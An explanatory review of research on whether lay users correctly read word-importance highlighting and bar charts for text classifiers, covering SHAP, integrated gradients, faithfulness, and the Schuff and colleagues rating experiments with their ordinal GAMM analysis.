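# Does highlighting help people judge which words a text classifier relies on? User studies, explanation formats and attention checks

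## What word-importance displays show and what it means to read them correctly

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as emails into folders or customer reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers learn from examples, and the rules they learn are often too complex for people to read directly. To explain a single decision, developers often give each word in the text a number for how much it influenced the outcome, then show users the numbers as colour behind the words or as a row of bars.

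These displays look as if they need no instructions, and in recent years researchers have tested whether that is true. They show the displays to lay participants, who are usually recruited online and are not required to have training in machine learning, and ask how they interpret them. "People understand the display" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

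### How a word gets its score

An imaginary classifier labels the review "Maria brought delicious soup" positive. It stores a weight for each word in its vocabulary, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and labels the review positive when the total is above zero. In its training reviews, customers who named their waiter were nearly always happy, so "Maria" has a weight of 1.0 and "delicious" only 0.5.

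An importance score is the number that an explanation method gives to a word for its influence on the model's prediction. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, treat an explanation method as a function from $\Sigma^n$ to $\mathbb{R}^n$, which takes a text of *n* words and returns *n* numbers. A higher number means a more important word. Punctuation marks count as words here. Maria's review has four words, so it gets four scores. The definition does not specify how to calculate the scores, and two methods matter for the experiments.

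Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. It starts from the model's average prediction, the best guess about a review whose words are all still hidden, then uncovers the words one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected prediction. When words interact, the credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order; in practice software approximates this average. For a classifier that only adds up weights, and on the assumption that words occur independently of one another, the procedure shrinks to one line:

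$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

Here $w_i$ is the word's weight, $x_i$ is 1 if the review contains the word and 0 if not, and $E[x_i]$ is the share of all reviews that contain it. The four scores below use invented shares.

| Word | Weight | Share of reviews with the word | SHAP score | Score divided by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1.0 | 2% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| brought | 0.0 | 5% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
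| delicious | 0.5 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| soup | 0.1 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The formula also gives scores to words that do not occur. If "terrible" has a weight of −1.5 and appears in a tenth of reviews, its absence from this review contributes −1.5 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.15 to the score. That is more than the presence of "soup" contributes, but highlighting cannot show it because "terrible" is not in the text.

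Integrated gradients comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers. The method starts from a baseline *x′* in which all those numbers are zero, moves in a straight line towards the real text *x*, and adds up along the way how sensitive the output *F* is to each number:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

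Between 20 and 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, and the scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. The method measures sensitivity along the whole path from the baseline because sensitivity at the end point alone can mislead. For example, if the output rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off, a method that measured sensitivity only on the flat part would give a score of zero to the input that caused the rise.

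The two methods nearly agree on the toy classifier, because integrated gradients returns the weights there, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the input of 1, while SHAP, which averages over orders, gives each input half. The researchers call a preference between the two answers somewhat subjective. They had also argued that integrated gradients was the only method with certain desirable properties, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since given four sets of conditions that single it out within a class of methods. A word's importance can therefore depend on the method chosen to measure it.

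### From score to colour or bar

Highlighting gives each word a background colour that gets stronger as the word's score rises. In Schuff and colleagues' scheme, the score sets the saturation of red, from white at 0 to pure red at 1. "Maria" would have a pure red background, "delicious" a medium pink one, "soup" a tint that some people might miss, and "brought" a white one. The bar chart format gives each word a bar in a separate area, where the bottom marks 0 and the top marks 1.

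Highlighting can leave out how much a word affected the model's output and in which direction. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) calculated SHAP scores for a fact-checking model and divided them all by the largest, 0.405, so that the colours would use the full range. Pure red in their display marks the highest score in the collection, but viewers cannot tell from it how far the word moved the model's output. A scale that runs from white to red also has no colour for words that counted against the predicted label. Sundararajan and colleagues coloured those words blue and used red for words that counted towards the label.

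### Faithfulness, reading and knowledge of the model

We can ask whether the scores in a word-importance display accurately reflect the model, whether viewers read those scores correctly, and whether viewers then know something true about the model.

An explanation is faithful if it is true to the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. One common test of faithfulness deletes the words with the highest scores and checks whether the prediction changes. The scores in the table pass this test, because deleting "Maria" lowers the toy classifier's total by 1.0 and deleting "delicious" lowers it by 0.5. They pass even though a waiter's name seems an odd way to decide whether a review is positive. Real models have similar quirks. Sundararajan and colleagues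 trained a model to recognise what kind of answer a question calls for, and their scores identified the name "charles" as a trigger for "yes or no".

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion has no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any method will be faithful everywhere, since an explanation simplifies, and would rather measure how faithful each one is. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares scores from SHAP and integrated gradients with the effects of directly changing 116 features inside a model. The scores correlated with the size of the effects at only 0.26 to 0.28 and had no reliable correlation with their direction. These were internal features and not words, so the figures do not carry over to highlighted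 text, but they give little reason to assume that such scores are faithful.

Reading a display correctly means understanding which words it marks as important, whether or not those marks are faithful to the classifier. Suppose a faithful display shows "Maria" on pure red, but a viewer answers that the name hardly mattered because names have nothing to do with good soup. That viewer has misread the display. Now suppose a poor explanation method puts "delicious" on pure red and leaves "Maria" almost white. A viewer who concludes that "delicious" determined the classifier's output has read the display correctly but has formed a false belief about the classifier. Schuff and colleagues also separate faithfulness from reading, noting that people can misperceive even entirely faithful scores.

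People who correctly read faithful scores may still learn little about the model. For example, they might be asked how the classifier will label "Maria brought cold soup". If "cold" has a weight of −0.7, the total is 0.4 and the label is still positive, but the first display didn't show how heavily "cold" counts. Predicting a model's output like this is called forward simulation. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of it with images. The 64 participants looked at example images and predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new one. Those who saw heatmaps over the examples were right 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045) and 50% for random guessing. The heatmaps drew people's attention to particular image features, but raised accuracy by only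 about five and a half percentage points.

Word-importance scores can help users perform better without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used.

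Early designers of word displays mostly assumed that people would read them correctly. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes an email program that sorted messages into folders and drew a bar for each word. The bar's position between "Required" and "Forbidden" showed how probable the word was in that folder, and users could drag the bar to correct the program. The designers chose bars partly because people can easily tell them apart by eye. The two-ended scale was meant to help users understand that a missing word could influence the result, an idea users had struggled with in earlier work. But the study, with 22 students working in pairs, looked for obstacles to correcting the program and did not measure whether participants misread the bars.

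A later program, EluciDebug, added a word cloud and highlighted the classifier's words inside each message. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested it with 77 people in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. Afterwards the participants said how the classifier would label twelve short messages and why, and a researcher graded the reasons. Understanding was 52% higher among those who had worked with the explanations. This is decent evidence about what participants knew of the model but weak evidence about how well they read the display, since someone who gave a wrong reason might have misjudged a bar or judged it well and drawn the wrong conclusion.

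### What counts as an accurate reading

Importance ratings have no right answer to check against, unlike forward simulation, where the model either labels the next review positive or does not. Suppose participants see "delicious" in a middling pink, representing a score of 0.46, and rate how important the word was to the model on a scale from 1 to 7. Mapping the score linearly onto the scale gives 3.8, but this assumes equal steps of redness, which nobody told the participants to use. A cautious person who saves 6 and 7 for redder words may see the shade exactly as well as someone who answers 5. Schuff and colleagues identify the lack of an "inherently correct ground truth perception" as a key difficulty in marking the answers.

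Researchers can instead treat ratings as accurate when they don't depend on irrelevant factors, and test whether they do. For example, a person should rate two words with the same shade alike, whether they have three letters or twelve. Jacovi and colleagues say that, ideally, the score alone would explain the ratings. Word length should therefore not help predict a rating once the analysis has accounted for the score and each participant's rating habits.

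Meeting this standard does not show that someone reads the display correctly. Someone who answers 4 every time meets it perfectly, and so does someone who takes deep red to mean "unimportant". Ratings therefore also have to rise with the score. Researchers also add trap questions, which have a known correct answer, to catch people who are not paying attention.

Defining a correct reading also requires deciding which factors are irrelevant. Word length clearly is, but saliency rank, the place of a word's score among the scores in its sentence, is harder to classify. The pink behind "delicious" may look strong when the other words are white and weak beside a pure red "Maria". Schuff and colleagues treat rank as a separate factor from the score, since changes to the other words can alter a word's rank without changing its score. Still, a person who compares words within a sentence is not obviously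 making a mistake, because SHAP and integrated gradients both divide one prediction among the words. Prior opinion is also hard to classify. Someone who distrusts the explanation method might rely on their own sense of what matters in a restaurant review, and so read the display poorly but quite possibly make a good guess about the model.

### Three suspected sources of misreading

The suspicion Schuff and colleagues discuss at most length is that people project their own reasoning onto the model. Someone deciding whether a review is positive would ignore a full stop, so they may discount one that the display shows in deep red. Habits from marking text on paper may add to this. People use highlighter pens for purposes such as memorising text, summarising a passage or flagging a surprise, so someone who sees "Maria" on red may wonder who marked the name and why, although the colour only represents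 a score.

Visual perception may also distort how people judge word importance. Longer words have larger coloured boxes behind them, so "delicious" has almost twice as much red as "Maria" at the same shade. Position could matter too. Eye-tracking studies of natural scenes have found that people tend to look towards the centre, so words in the middle of a sentence might get more attention.

Participants' readings may also change with practice. A participant doesn't know how red the colours get when rating the first sentence, but after a hundred sentences they have seen the whole range and may use the rating scale differently. Researchers can check for this by recording the display index, which is each sentence's position in the order shown to the participant.

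These influences would be hard to separate if the scores came from a real model. A decent sentiment classifier will usually give "delicious" a high score, so a participant who rates the word 6 could be relying on the colour or on their own opinion. With random scores, "delicious" is as likely to be white as red, so a rating that stays high when the word is white must be due to something other than the colour.

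## The 2022 English study: task, interface and materials

Schuff and colleagues used random scores to test what besides colour affects how important people think a word is to a model. They recruited 50 lay participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and presented the task as judging a model that classifies the sentiment of customer reviews. Each participant saw 150 highlighted sentences and rated one word in each, giving 7,500 ratings in total. Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but word length and several other factors also affected them.

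### The screen and the question

A participant sees a sentence such as "Great Service, Thanks Don ." with a coloured background behind the words. The question below it is, "How important (1-7) do you think the word 'Don' was to the model?" The participant answers using a row of seven numbered buttons, of which only 1 ("not important at all") and 7 ("very important") have labels, and can add a comment in a field underneath. The researchers also recorded how long each answer took.

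The instructions explained that redder words had more influence, and one participant recalled this in a comment. But the published screenshot shows no "positive" or "negative" label for the review, so participants rated how important a word was to a decision they could not see.

The scale starts at no importance and has no negative values, which suits a display that runs from white to red. Asking one question per word keeps the task short enough to repeat 150 times, but makes each rating a rough measurement. Someone who rates a word 5 might have rated it 4 on another screen, and some people rate everything high. With 150 answers from each person, the analysis can at least estimate that person's rating habits.

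The wording of the question is a bigger problem, because it asks what participants think mattered to the model rather than what the highlighting shows. One participant gave the full stop in "Room was amazing ." a 3, and commented that they were unsure why a full stop would be important even though the AI had coloured it red. This person apparently knew what the colour meant but did not quite believe it. A low rating for a red word can therefore come from misreading the highlighting or from doubting it, and we can't tell which from the number alone. Asking how important the word was "according to the highlighting" would have been closer to a pure test of reading, but it might also have discouraged people from projecting their own reasoning onto the model, which the researchers wanted to study.

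Jacovi and colleagues reused the question and most of the setup in their 2023 study. They accepted workers from English-speaking countries who had at least 5,000 approved tasks on the platform and an approval rate of 95%, and paid them an average of $8.95 an hour. People with that much experience are used to rating scales and odd instructions, so they may respond somewhat differently from users of an email program.

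### Short reviews with no repeated words

The sentences came from the Universal Dependencies English Web Treebank, a collection of web texts with labels for each word's grammatical role. The labels let the researchers test whether grammar affects the ratings. They used only sentences from online reviews, to make the story about a sentiment model plausible, then filtered them and drew 150 at random.

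They left out every sentence with a word that the treebank splits in two, such as "it's" ("it" plus "'s"), because showing the halves separately would break the spelling. They also left out sentences in which a word appeared more than once. The question identifies a word only by its spelling, so it would be ambiguous in a sentence with two instances of "was". Finally, they removed sentences longer than 11 tokens (words or punctuation marks), a limit one standard deviation above the average length of the sentences that had passed the other two rules.

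"The soup was cold and the bread was stale, but I didn't mind." breaks all three rules because it repeats "was", contains "didn't" and has 16 tokens. The sentences that pass are short and tend to make a single point, such as "Absolutely amazing job !", "Would do business with them again ." and the single word "best".

The rules make the experiment cleaner but exclude some of the sentences that are hardest to explain. Reviewers often weigh good against bad in longer sentences, and they often reverse a sentiment with a contraction such as "wasn't". Highlighting may be harder to interpret when the meaning depends on several words combined. The study also didn't show whole reviews, where a viewer might compare colours across several lines.

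### How a score becomes an area of red

As a word's score rose, only the saturation of its red background changed, while the brightness stayed at its maximum. A screen mixes red, green and blue light, each on a scale from 0 to 255, so a score of *s* gives:

$$R = 255, \qquad G = B = 255\,(1 - s)$$

The rule is easy to reproduce and uses the full range, but equal steps in the score do not look equal. On the standard CIE lightness scale, white is 100, the pink for a score of 0.5 is about 68 and pure red is about 53. The first half of the score range therefore darkens the background about twice as much as the second half, so strong reds may be harder to tell apart than pale ones.

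The researchers used a fixed-width font, in which every character takes up the same space, and left uncoloured gaps of equal width between words. The coloured area behind a word is therefore exactly proportional to its number of characters. When "disgusting" and "ok" have the same colour, "disgusting" has five times the coloured area. In an ordinary font such as Arial, "common" is more than twice as wide as "little", although both have six letters. Some fonts also merge pairs of letters into a single shape.

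Area could matter if people respond to the total amount of red rather than its strength. Suppose "disgusting" has a score of 0.2 and "ok" a score of 1. Multiplying each score by the word's number of letters gives 2 for both. Someone who judged by the total amount of red would rate the two words alike, although the score for "ok" is five times higher.

The drawback of the fixed-width font is that longer words always have larger coloured areas. If people rate "disgusting" above "ok" at the same shade, the reason may be the larger red box or a belief that longer words carry more meaning. The researchers could have separated these explanations by giving some short words extra-wide boxes. They later tested a bar chart version, which also helps separate them because a long word gets no more drawing space than a short one.

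### One word per sentence, in a different order for everyone

Participants rated one randomly chosen word in each sentence. If they had rated every word, their first answer might have influenced the rest. They would also have seen fewer sentences, since 150 ratings would cover only 25 six-word sentences. But because each participant rated only one word per sentence, the researchers could not directly check whether a participant would correctly rank a sentence's words by importance.

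Each participant saw all 150 sentences in a new random order. This largely rules out changes in the ratings over time that are due to the sentences themselves, as might happen if everyone rated the same enthusiastic reviews first and the same dull ones last. A change could still come from either practice or boredom, since someone who has rated 140 words may have learned how the colours work or may just want to finish.

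The researchers left out a training phase, such as ten practice sentences, because they wanted to see how ratings change from the first screen onwards. They reasoned that if misreading fades with experience, people who audit a model should look at enough of its predictions for the misreading to fade.

Without practice screens, participants start rating before they have seen the full range of colours, though this probably does not last long. A sentence of six words with random scores has a $1 - 0.9^6$, or about 47%, chance of including at least one score above 0.9. After five such sentences, the chance is about 96%. A few practice screens would have shown nearly everyone the full range, and any slower change over the remaining sentences would still have been visible. Leaving them out seems reasonable for studying beginners, but it makes the early ratings a poor guide to how trained users read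 the display.

### The argument over random scores

The computer gave every word a random score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and generated new scores for each participant. One person might see "amazing" in deep red and the full stop in white, while another might see the opposite.

This means that the ratings cover pale and strong colours equally well, and that the colours have no systematic connection with the words. Drawing new scores for each participant also makes chance correlations smaller. If all 50 people had rated the same 150 words in the same shades, the chance correlation between word length and colour would typically have been about 0.08. With 7,500 separate draws, it is typically about 0.01.

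The trade-off was that the researchers could not measure how far people agree about a particular display, because practically no two participants saw the same one. They accepted this because they wanted varied data for modeling the general relationship between the display and the ratings, rather than an accurate average rating for each word.

Schuff and colleagues also defend scores that make no sense as explanations, arguing that a score should reflect the model's reasoning, which "might very well not make sense at ...". This seems right, because an explanation ought to expose a classifier that relies on a waiter's name. If people read highlighting correctly only when it agrees with common sense, they will misread it when the model is doing something strange.

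Random scores remove the connection between a word and its score, but a word's score is still correlated with its saliency rank. A word with a score of 0.95 will nearly always be among the reddest in its sentence. For six words with random scores, the correlation between score and rank is about 0.85, so the analysis has to separate the effects of two closely related factors.

Random scores also lack the patterns of real ones. Jacovi and colleagues ran their experiment with random scores and again with SHAP scores. Word length and display index affected the ratings in both cases, but the influence of neighbouring words differed. Within common phrases such as "New York", the word on the left affected the rating when the scores were random, and the word on the right did when they were SHAP scores. The researchers suspect this is because the SHAP scores of adjacent words depend on each other.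 The two versions had different participants, 64 in one and 36 in the other, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Still, the difference suggests that random scores are better for studying the effect of a single word's length than effects that depend on how several scores combine.

Random scores may also affect how much participants trust the model. With random scores, the full stop in "Room was amazing ." is redder than "amazing" half the time. After dozens of such screens, a participant may decide that the model is broken and fall back on their own opinion, and the experiment would then exaggerate how much people project their own reasoning onto a working model. Participants might instead learn that common sense doesn't help them judge this model and start to rely on the colours alone.

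A later study by the same researchers, which used integrated gradients, again found an effect of word length. It found no significant effect of a word's sentiment, which had affected the ratings in the experiment with random scores. This fits the idea that absurd colours encourage people to use their own judgement, but does not settle the question. The later study had fewer ratings of ordinary highlighting, and real scores tend to be high for emotional words anyway, which makes a separate effect of sentiment harder to detect.

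### No condition without highlighting

Every participant saw highlighted sentences, and no comparison group rated the same words in plain text. We therefore cannot tell whether highlighting causes the effect of word length or merely fails to remove it. People might already favour longer words and rate "disgusting" as more important than "ok" even without colours. But if the preference appears only with highlighting, the larger coloured boxes are the likely cause and a different display should help. The words with white backgrounds cannot replace a plain-text group, because a white background means that the word had no influence.

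This gap does not undermine the claim that ratings depend on more than the score. Because the scores were random, a consistent difference between long and short words highlighted in the same shade must come from something other than the scores. The gap matters for explaining that difference, and even more for judging whether highlighting is useful. The experiment cannot show that highlighting helps people understand a classifier, because it did not use one. A test of whether the display teaches people anything needs a real model, a question with a right answer, and a group that sees no explanation.

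The study's first author later ran an experiment reported in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing* (Schuff, 2024). It used a simple classifier that looks up a sentiment value for each word in a dictionary and adds up the values. Of the 200 participants, 150 were divided equally between six conditions: no explanation, highlighting or a bar chart, each with or without a box for trying out their own sentences. The other 50 saw no explanations and worked with versions of the classifier that had random noise in the word values. Everyone studied 20 example predictions, half of them wrong, and then guessed how the classifier would label new sentences.

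The explanation format had no significant effect on how often participants guessed correctly (p = 0.24). With 25 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. The colours and bars also showed only the size of each word's value, so participants had to work out from the example predictions whether a word such as "cold" counted towards a positive or negative label.

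## The 2022 English study: analysis and findings

Schuff and colleagues tested nine factors besides colour, such as word length and grammatical role, and five had small but statistically significant effects on the ratings. Changing a word's background from white to pure red raises its average rating by more than four points on the seven-point scale. The published curves suggest that none of the other factors changes it by much more than half a point.

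The researchers analysed the ratings with an ordinal generalised additive mixed model (GAMM), which extends ordinary linear regression in several ways. Before fitting it, they removed 8 ratings of words with 20 or more characters and 50 ratings that took a minute or longer, which left 7,442 ratings.

### Allowing for people who rate high or low

A simple linear regression with two factors would look like this:

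$$\text{rating} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{score} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{length} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\beta_2$ is the number of points each extra letter adds to a word's rating at a fixed importance score, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the rating that the two factors cannot explain. If people judged by colour alone, $\beta_2$ would be zero.

This regression treats each rating as if it came from a different person, but each participant gave about 150. In *Ordinal GAMMs*, an introduction to the method, Divjak and Baayen (2017) point out that some raters tend to give high scores and others are more cautious. If a generous rater happens to see many long words, the regression may attribute the high ratings to word length. It will also underestimate the uncertainty in its results, because 150 answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of 150 people.

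Random effects solve this problem by giving each participant two adjustments. One raises or lowers all of that person's ratings, and the other changes how strongly they depend on colour. Suppose Ana gives white words a 1 and pure red words a 7, while Ben gives them a 3 and a 5. Both put the words in the right order, but Ben responds to colour only a third as strongly. The two adjustments let the regression fit both people without treating Ben's narrower range of ratings as an effect of the words he saw.

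The analysis made the same two adjustments for each of the 150 sentences, one for the general level of the ratings and one for the response to colour. The participants clearly differed in both respects (p < 0.0001), but the sentences did not (p = 0.93 and 0.23, respectively). Once the analysis had accounted for a word's colour, length and other measured properties, the review it came from made little difference to its rating.

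### Turning a hidden scale into seven answers

Ratings are also ranked answers, not measurements. People may find it harder to move from 6 to 7 than from 3 to 4, and a linear model can predict impossible ratings such as 7.4. Researchers could round such predictions to the nearest answer, but Divjak and Baayen object that any choice of boundaries would be arbitrary.

An ordinal regression estimates the boundaries from the data. It assumes that each participant has a continuous impression of a word's importance, which the researchers cannot observe, and reports it as one of seven answers. The factors determine a hidden value $\mu$, a random error $\varepsilon$ moves the impression above or below it, and six cut points divide the scale into seven ranges. The chance of a rating *r* is:

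$$\Pr(\text{rating} = r) = F(\alpha_r - \mu) - F(\alpha_{r-1} - \mu), \qquad F(x) = \frac{e^x}{1 + e^x}$$

The $\alpha$s are the cut points, with $\alpha_0 = -\infty$ and $\alpha_7 = \infty$, and *F* is the logistic curve, which gives the chance that the error is below *x*. In the English study the cut points were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22. The program sets the first cut point to −1 by convention and estimates the others, because the data cannot determine both the cut points and the general level of the hidden values (Wood, *GAM ordered categorical family*, the manual page for this part of the software).

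Suppose a word's hidden value is 4.0 and an irrelevant factor, such as the word's length, adds 0.5. These two numbers are invented for illustration, but the cut points come from the study.

| Rating | Range of the impression (μ + ε) | Chance when μ = 4.0 | Chance when μ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below −1 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 2 | −1 to 1.31 | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 1.31 to 3.29 | 26.6% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 3.29 to 5.15 | 43.0% | 42.7% |
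| 5 | 5.15 to 7.1 | 19.7% | 27.4% |
| 6 | 7.1 to 9.22 | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| 7 | above 9.22 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The chance of a rating of 5 or more is 1 − F(5.15 − 4.0), or about 24%. The extra 0.5 raises it to about 34%. The average rating rises only from about 3.9 to 4.1, and the most likely rating is 4 in both cases.

The ordinal version can predict ratings noticeably better. Divjak and Baayen used it on Polish speakers' ratings of how natural sentences sounded, on a five-point scale. It predicted the exact rating 36.5% of the time, compared with about 28.9% for a similar regression that treated the ratings as ordinary numbers.

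### Curves instead of straight lines

A straight line cannot describe a factor that raises ratings up to a point and then lowers them. The GAMM therefore replaces terms such as $\beta_2 \cdot \text{length}$ with flexible curves:

$$\mu = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{score}) + f_2(\text{length}) + f_3(\text{display index}) + \dots$$

The full equation also includes the adjustments for participants and sentences. Capitalization and grammatical role are categories, so each category gets a constant instead of a curve. The researchers added a term for every pair of numerical factors in case, for example, word length matters more for some colours than for others.

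A very flexible curve could pass close to every rating, but it would then mostly describe noise. The fitting procedure therefore penalises bends, so a curve bends only where this improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. A curve's effective degrees of freedom measure how much flexibility remains after the penalty. A value of 1 corresponds to a straight line, and higher values correspond to curves with more bends.

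The usual penalty does not apply to straight lines, so it cannot remove a factor entirely. Schuff and colleagues added a second penalty on the slope, which can shrink a term to zero, according to the R Project's manual for the software. Effective degrees of freedom near zero mean that the fitted curve is flat and the factor has no effect on its own. A steep line and a barely sloping one can both have a value of about 1, so the value does not measure the size of an effect.

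### Which factors affected the ratings

The table lists the results for the eight numerical factors. A larger F is stronger evidence that the curve is not flat, and p is the chance of seeing evidence at least that strong if the factor had no effect.

| Factor | Effective degrees of freedom | F | p | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance score (colour) | 12.10 | 728.87 | < 0.0001 | rises, except close to 1 |
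| Saliency rank | 0.96 | 4.44 | < 0.0001 | falls from the reddest word in a sentence to the palest |
| Word length | 2.54 | 4.18 | < 0.0001 | rises to about eight letters, then falls |
| Display index | 1.09 | 2.09 | 0.0001 | rises in nearly a straight line |
| Sentence length | 0.92 | 1.75 | 0.0001 | falls as sentences get longer |
| Sentiment of the word | 2.13 | 1.62 | 0.0065 | U-shaped, lowest for slightly positive words |
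| Word frequency | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.11 | flat |
| Word position | 0.0005 | < 0.0001 | 0.79 | flat |

Colour had by far the strongest effect. People generally rated redder words as more important, so most of them understood the basic idea of the highlighting. The relationship was far from linear, which is unsurprising because equal steps in saturation do not look equal. Ratings also stopped rising reliably for scores close to 1, perhaps because people have trouble telling the strongest reds apart.

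Ratings rose during the experiment. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants start cautiously to leave room for stronger colours later, then adjust once they have seen more of the range. Tiredness is another possible cause. In *The Cave of Shadows*, Baayen, Vasishth and colleagues (2015) list learning, fatigue and changes in attention as likely causes of such trends. Learning the colour range is hard to accept as the only explanation, because the rise continued to the 150th sentence and nearly everyone would have seen almost all of the range within the first few sentences. People may take much longer to settle on how to use the seven buttons.

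Higher ratings are also not necessarily more accurate. If practice made people more accurate, irrelevant factors such as word length should influence them less over time. The effect of word length did change during the experiment (F = 0.66, p = 0.0026), but the tendency to rate very long words lower grew stronger until about the 55th sentence and then weakened. The researchers had no explanation for the initial increase.

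They attribute the general effect of word length to the larger coloured boxes behind longer words. This fits the rise up to eight letters but not the fall afterwards, because the boxes keep growing. Word familiarity may partly explain the fall. The interaction between word length and word frequency was the strongest pairwise interaction (F = 6.55, p < 0.0001), so length affected common and rare words differently. Very long words are also scarce in short reviews, so the curve is less certain at those lengths. The effects of word length and display index both recur in the German repetition and in the later English data of Jacovi and colleagues, so neither is likely to be specific to these 50 participants.

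### Judging words against the rest of the sentence

The results for sentence length and saliency rank both suggest that people compare the colours within a sentence instead of judging each one on a fixed scale from white to pure red. People apparently tend to rate the same shade higher when it is the reddest in its sentence than when most of the other words are redder. The researchers divided each word's rank by the number of words in the sentence, so the palest word always has a value of 1.

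Some participants described doing this. One gave "Best" a 2 in "Best Electrician in Florence" because its light pink was weaker than the reds of the other words. Another gave "Absolutely" a 3 in "Absolutely amazing job !" because it seemed to be the third darkest of four levels. The same person gave "Love" a 4 in "Love Hop City" because it was so much lighter than the darkest word.

The effect of sentence length may have a similar cause. With random scores, the gap between the reddest and the palest word averages 0.33 in a two-word sentence and 0.82 in a ten-word one. Schuff and colleagues argue that people hesitate to give very high ratings when they see a wide range of colours and don't know where the maximum lies. A simpler explanation is that a word in a two-word review makes up half of the text, so people may reasonably expect it to matter more than one word out of ten. The effect recurs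 in the German study, but this doesn't favour either explanation.

The evidence for saliency rank is weaker than its p-value suggests. According to R Documentation's *Summary for a GAM fit*, the software's p-values are approximate and can be too low when factors are closely related. A word's rank depends heavily on its score, so if the analysis gets the effect of colour slightly wrong, some of the error may appear as an effect of rank. The rank effect did not recur in the German study, but it did in the researchers' third experiment, which used integrated gradients. The participants' comments make it more believable that people compare words, but they can't be used to estimate how many people do. The published selection contains nine comments from only five people, and the person who counted levels of red wrote three of the comments.

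### Answering from one's own opinion

The researchers also used a sentiment dictionary to score how positive or negative each word is, on a scale from −1 to 1. Participants rated strongly positive and strongly negative words as more important to the model than nearly neutral words with the same colour. For example, if "horrible" and "Tuesday" are equally pink, people tend to consider "horrible" more important.

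Schuff and colleagues interpret this as attribute substitution, the psychological term for answering an easier question in place of a hard one, often without noticing. Working out how a model uses a word is hard, so the easier question of whether the word would help a person judge the review influences participants' ratings. The participant who gave a red full stop only a 3, unsure why punctuation would matter, appears to have done something similar.

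The researchers list another comment as evidence of the same habit, but it shows the opposite, a participant letting the colour override their own opinion. The review consisted of the single word "best". The participant thought that the only word in a review ought to be important, but rated it 2 because the colour was so light.

The statistical evidence for an effect of sentiment is also the weakest of the five. The researchers tested ten factors, including colour, and a common correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The p-value for sentiment was 0.0065, slightly above this threshold, while those for the other four effects were well below it. Sentiment also had no significant effect in the experiment with integrated gradients. The study therefore gives only modest support to the plausible idea that people use their own opinions.

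*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) had already raised the problem of belief bias in studies of explanations. Belief bias means judging a statement by whether it fits what one already believes rather than by its logic. A standard example is the argument "if all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly". The conclusion follows from the premises, but people reject this argument more often than the same argument about cats because they know that birds fly.

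González and colleagues argued that the same bias can distort comparisons between explanation methods. If a model usually gives sensible answers, participants can predict them by working out the right answer themselves, and the explanation gets credit for their knowledge. The researchers tested this with models that answer a question by picking out words from a passage. One model was usually right. They had trained another to answer with the first occurrence, in the passage, of the question's last word.

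In the first experiment, 123 people predicted the models' answers. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the ten highest-scoring words highlighted. The scores came from either integrated gradients or plain gradients, a simpler method that measures sensitivity only at the text itself. The table gives the share of correct predictions on ordinary passages.

| Model | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
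|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Silly rule | 16% | 58% | 69% |

Without highlighting, people rarely worked out the silly rule, even though they saw the model's answer after each guess. They chose the right answer to the question 48% of the time, three times as often as they chose the model's answer. They did much better with highlighting. The ranking of the two methods depended on the model, and a test on the good model alone would have favored integrated gradients.

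In the second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and picked the one they thought would perform better. When one model was good and the other followed the silly rule, they chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, a difference that was not significant. When the alternative was a mediocre model whose behaviour was less obviously strange, accuracy fell to 52% with integrated gradients but only to 85% with plain gradients. González and colleagues think people could no longer succeed just by picking the model whose highlights looked sensible.

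These results show that prior beliefs can change which explanation method appears to work best, and that highlighting can overcome such beliefs, since people learned to predict a rule they would never have expected. Some of that improvement may be less impressive than it looks, because the highlighted words could include the answer. González and colleagues didn't measure whether people misjudge the strength of a colour. Schuff and colleagues added that measurement.

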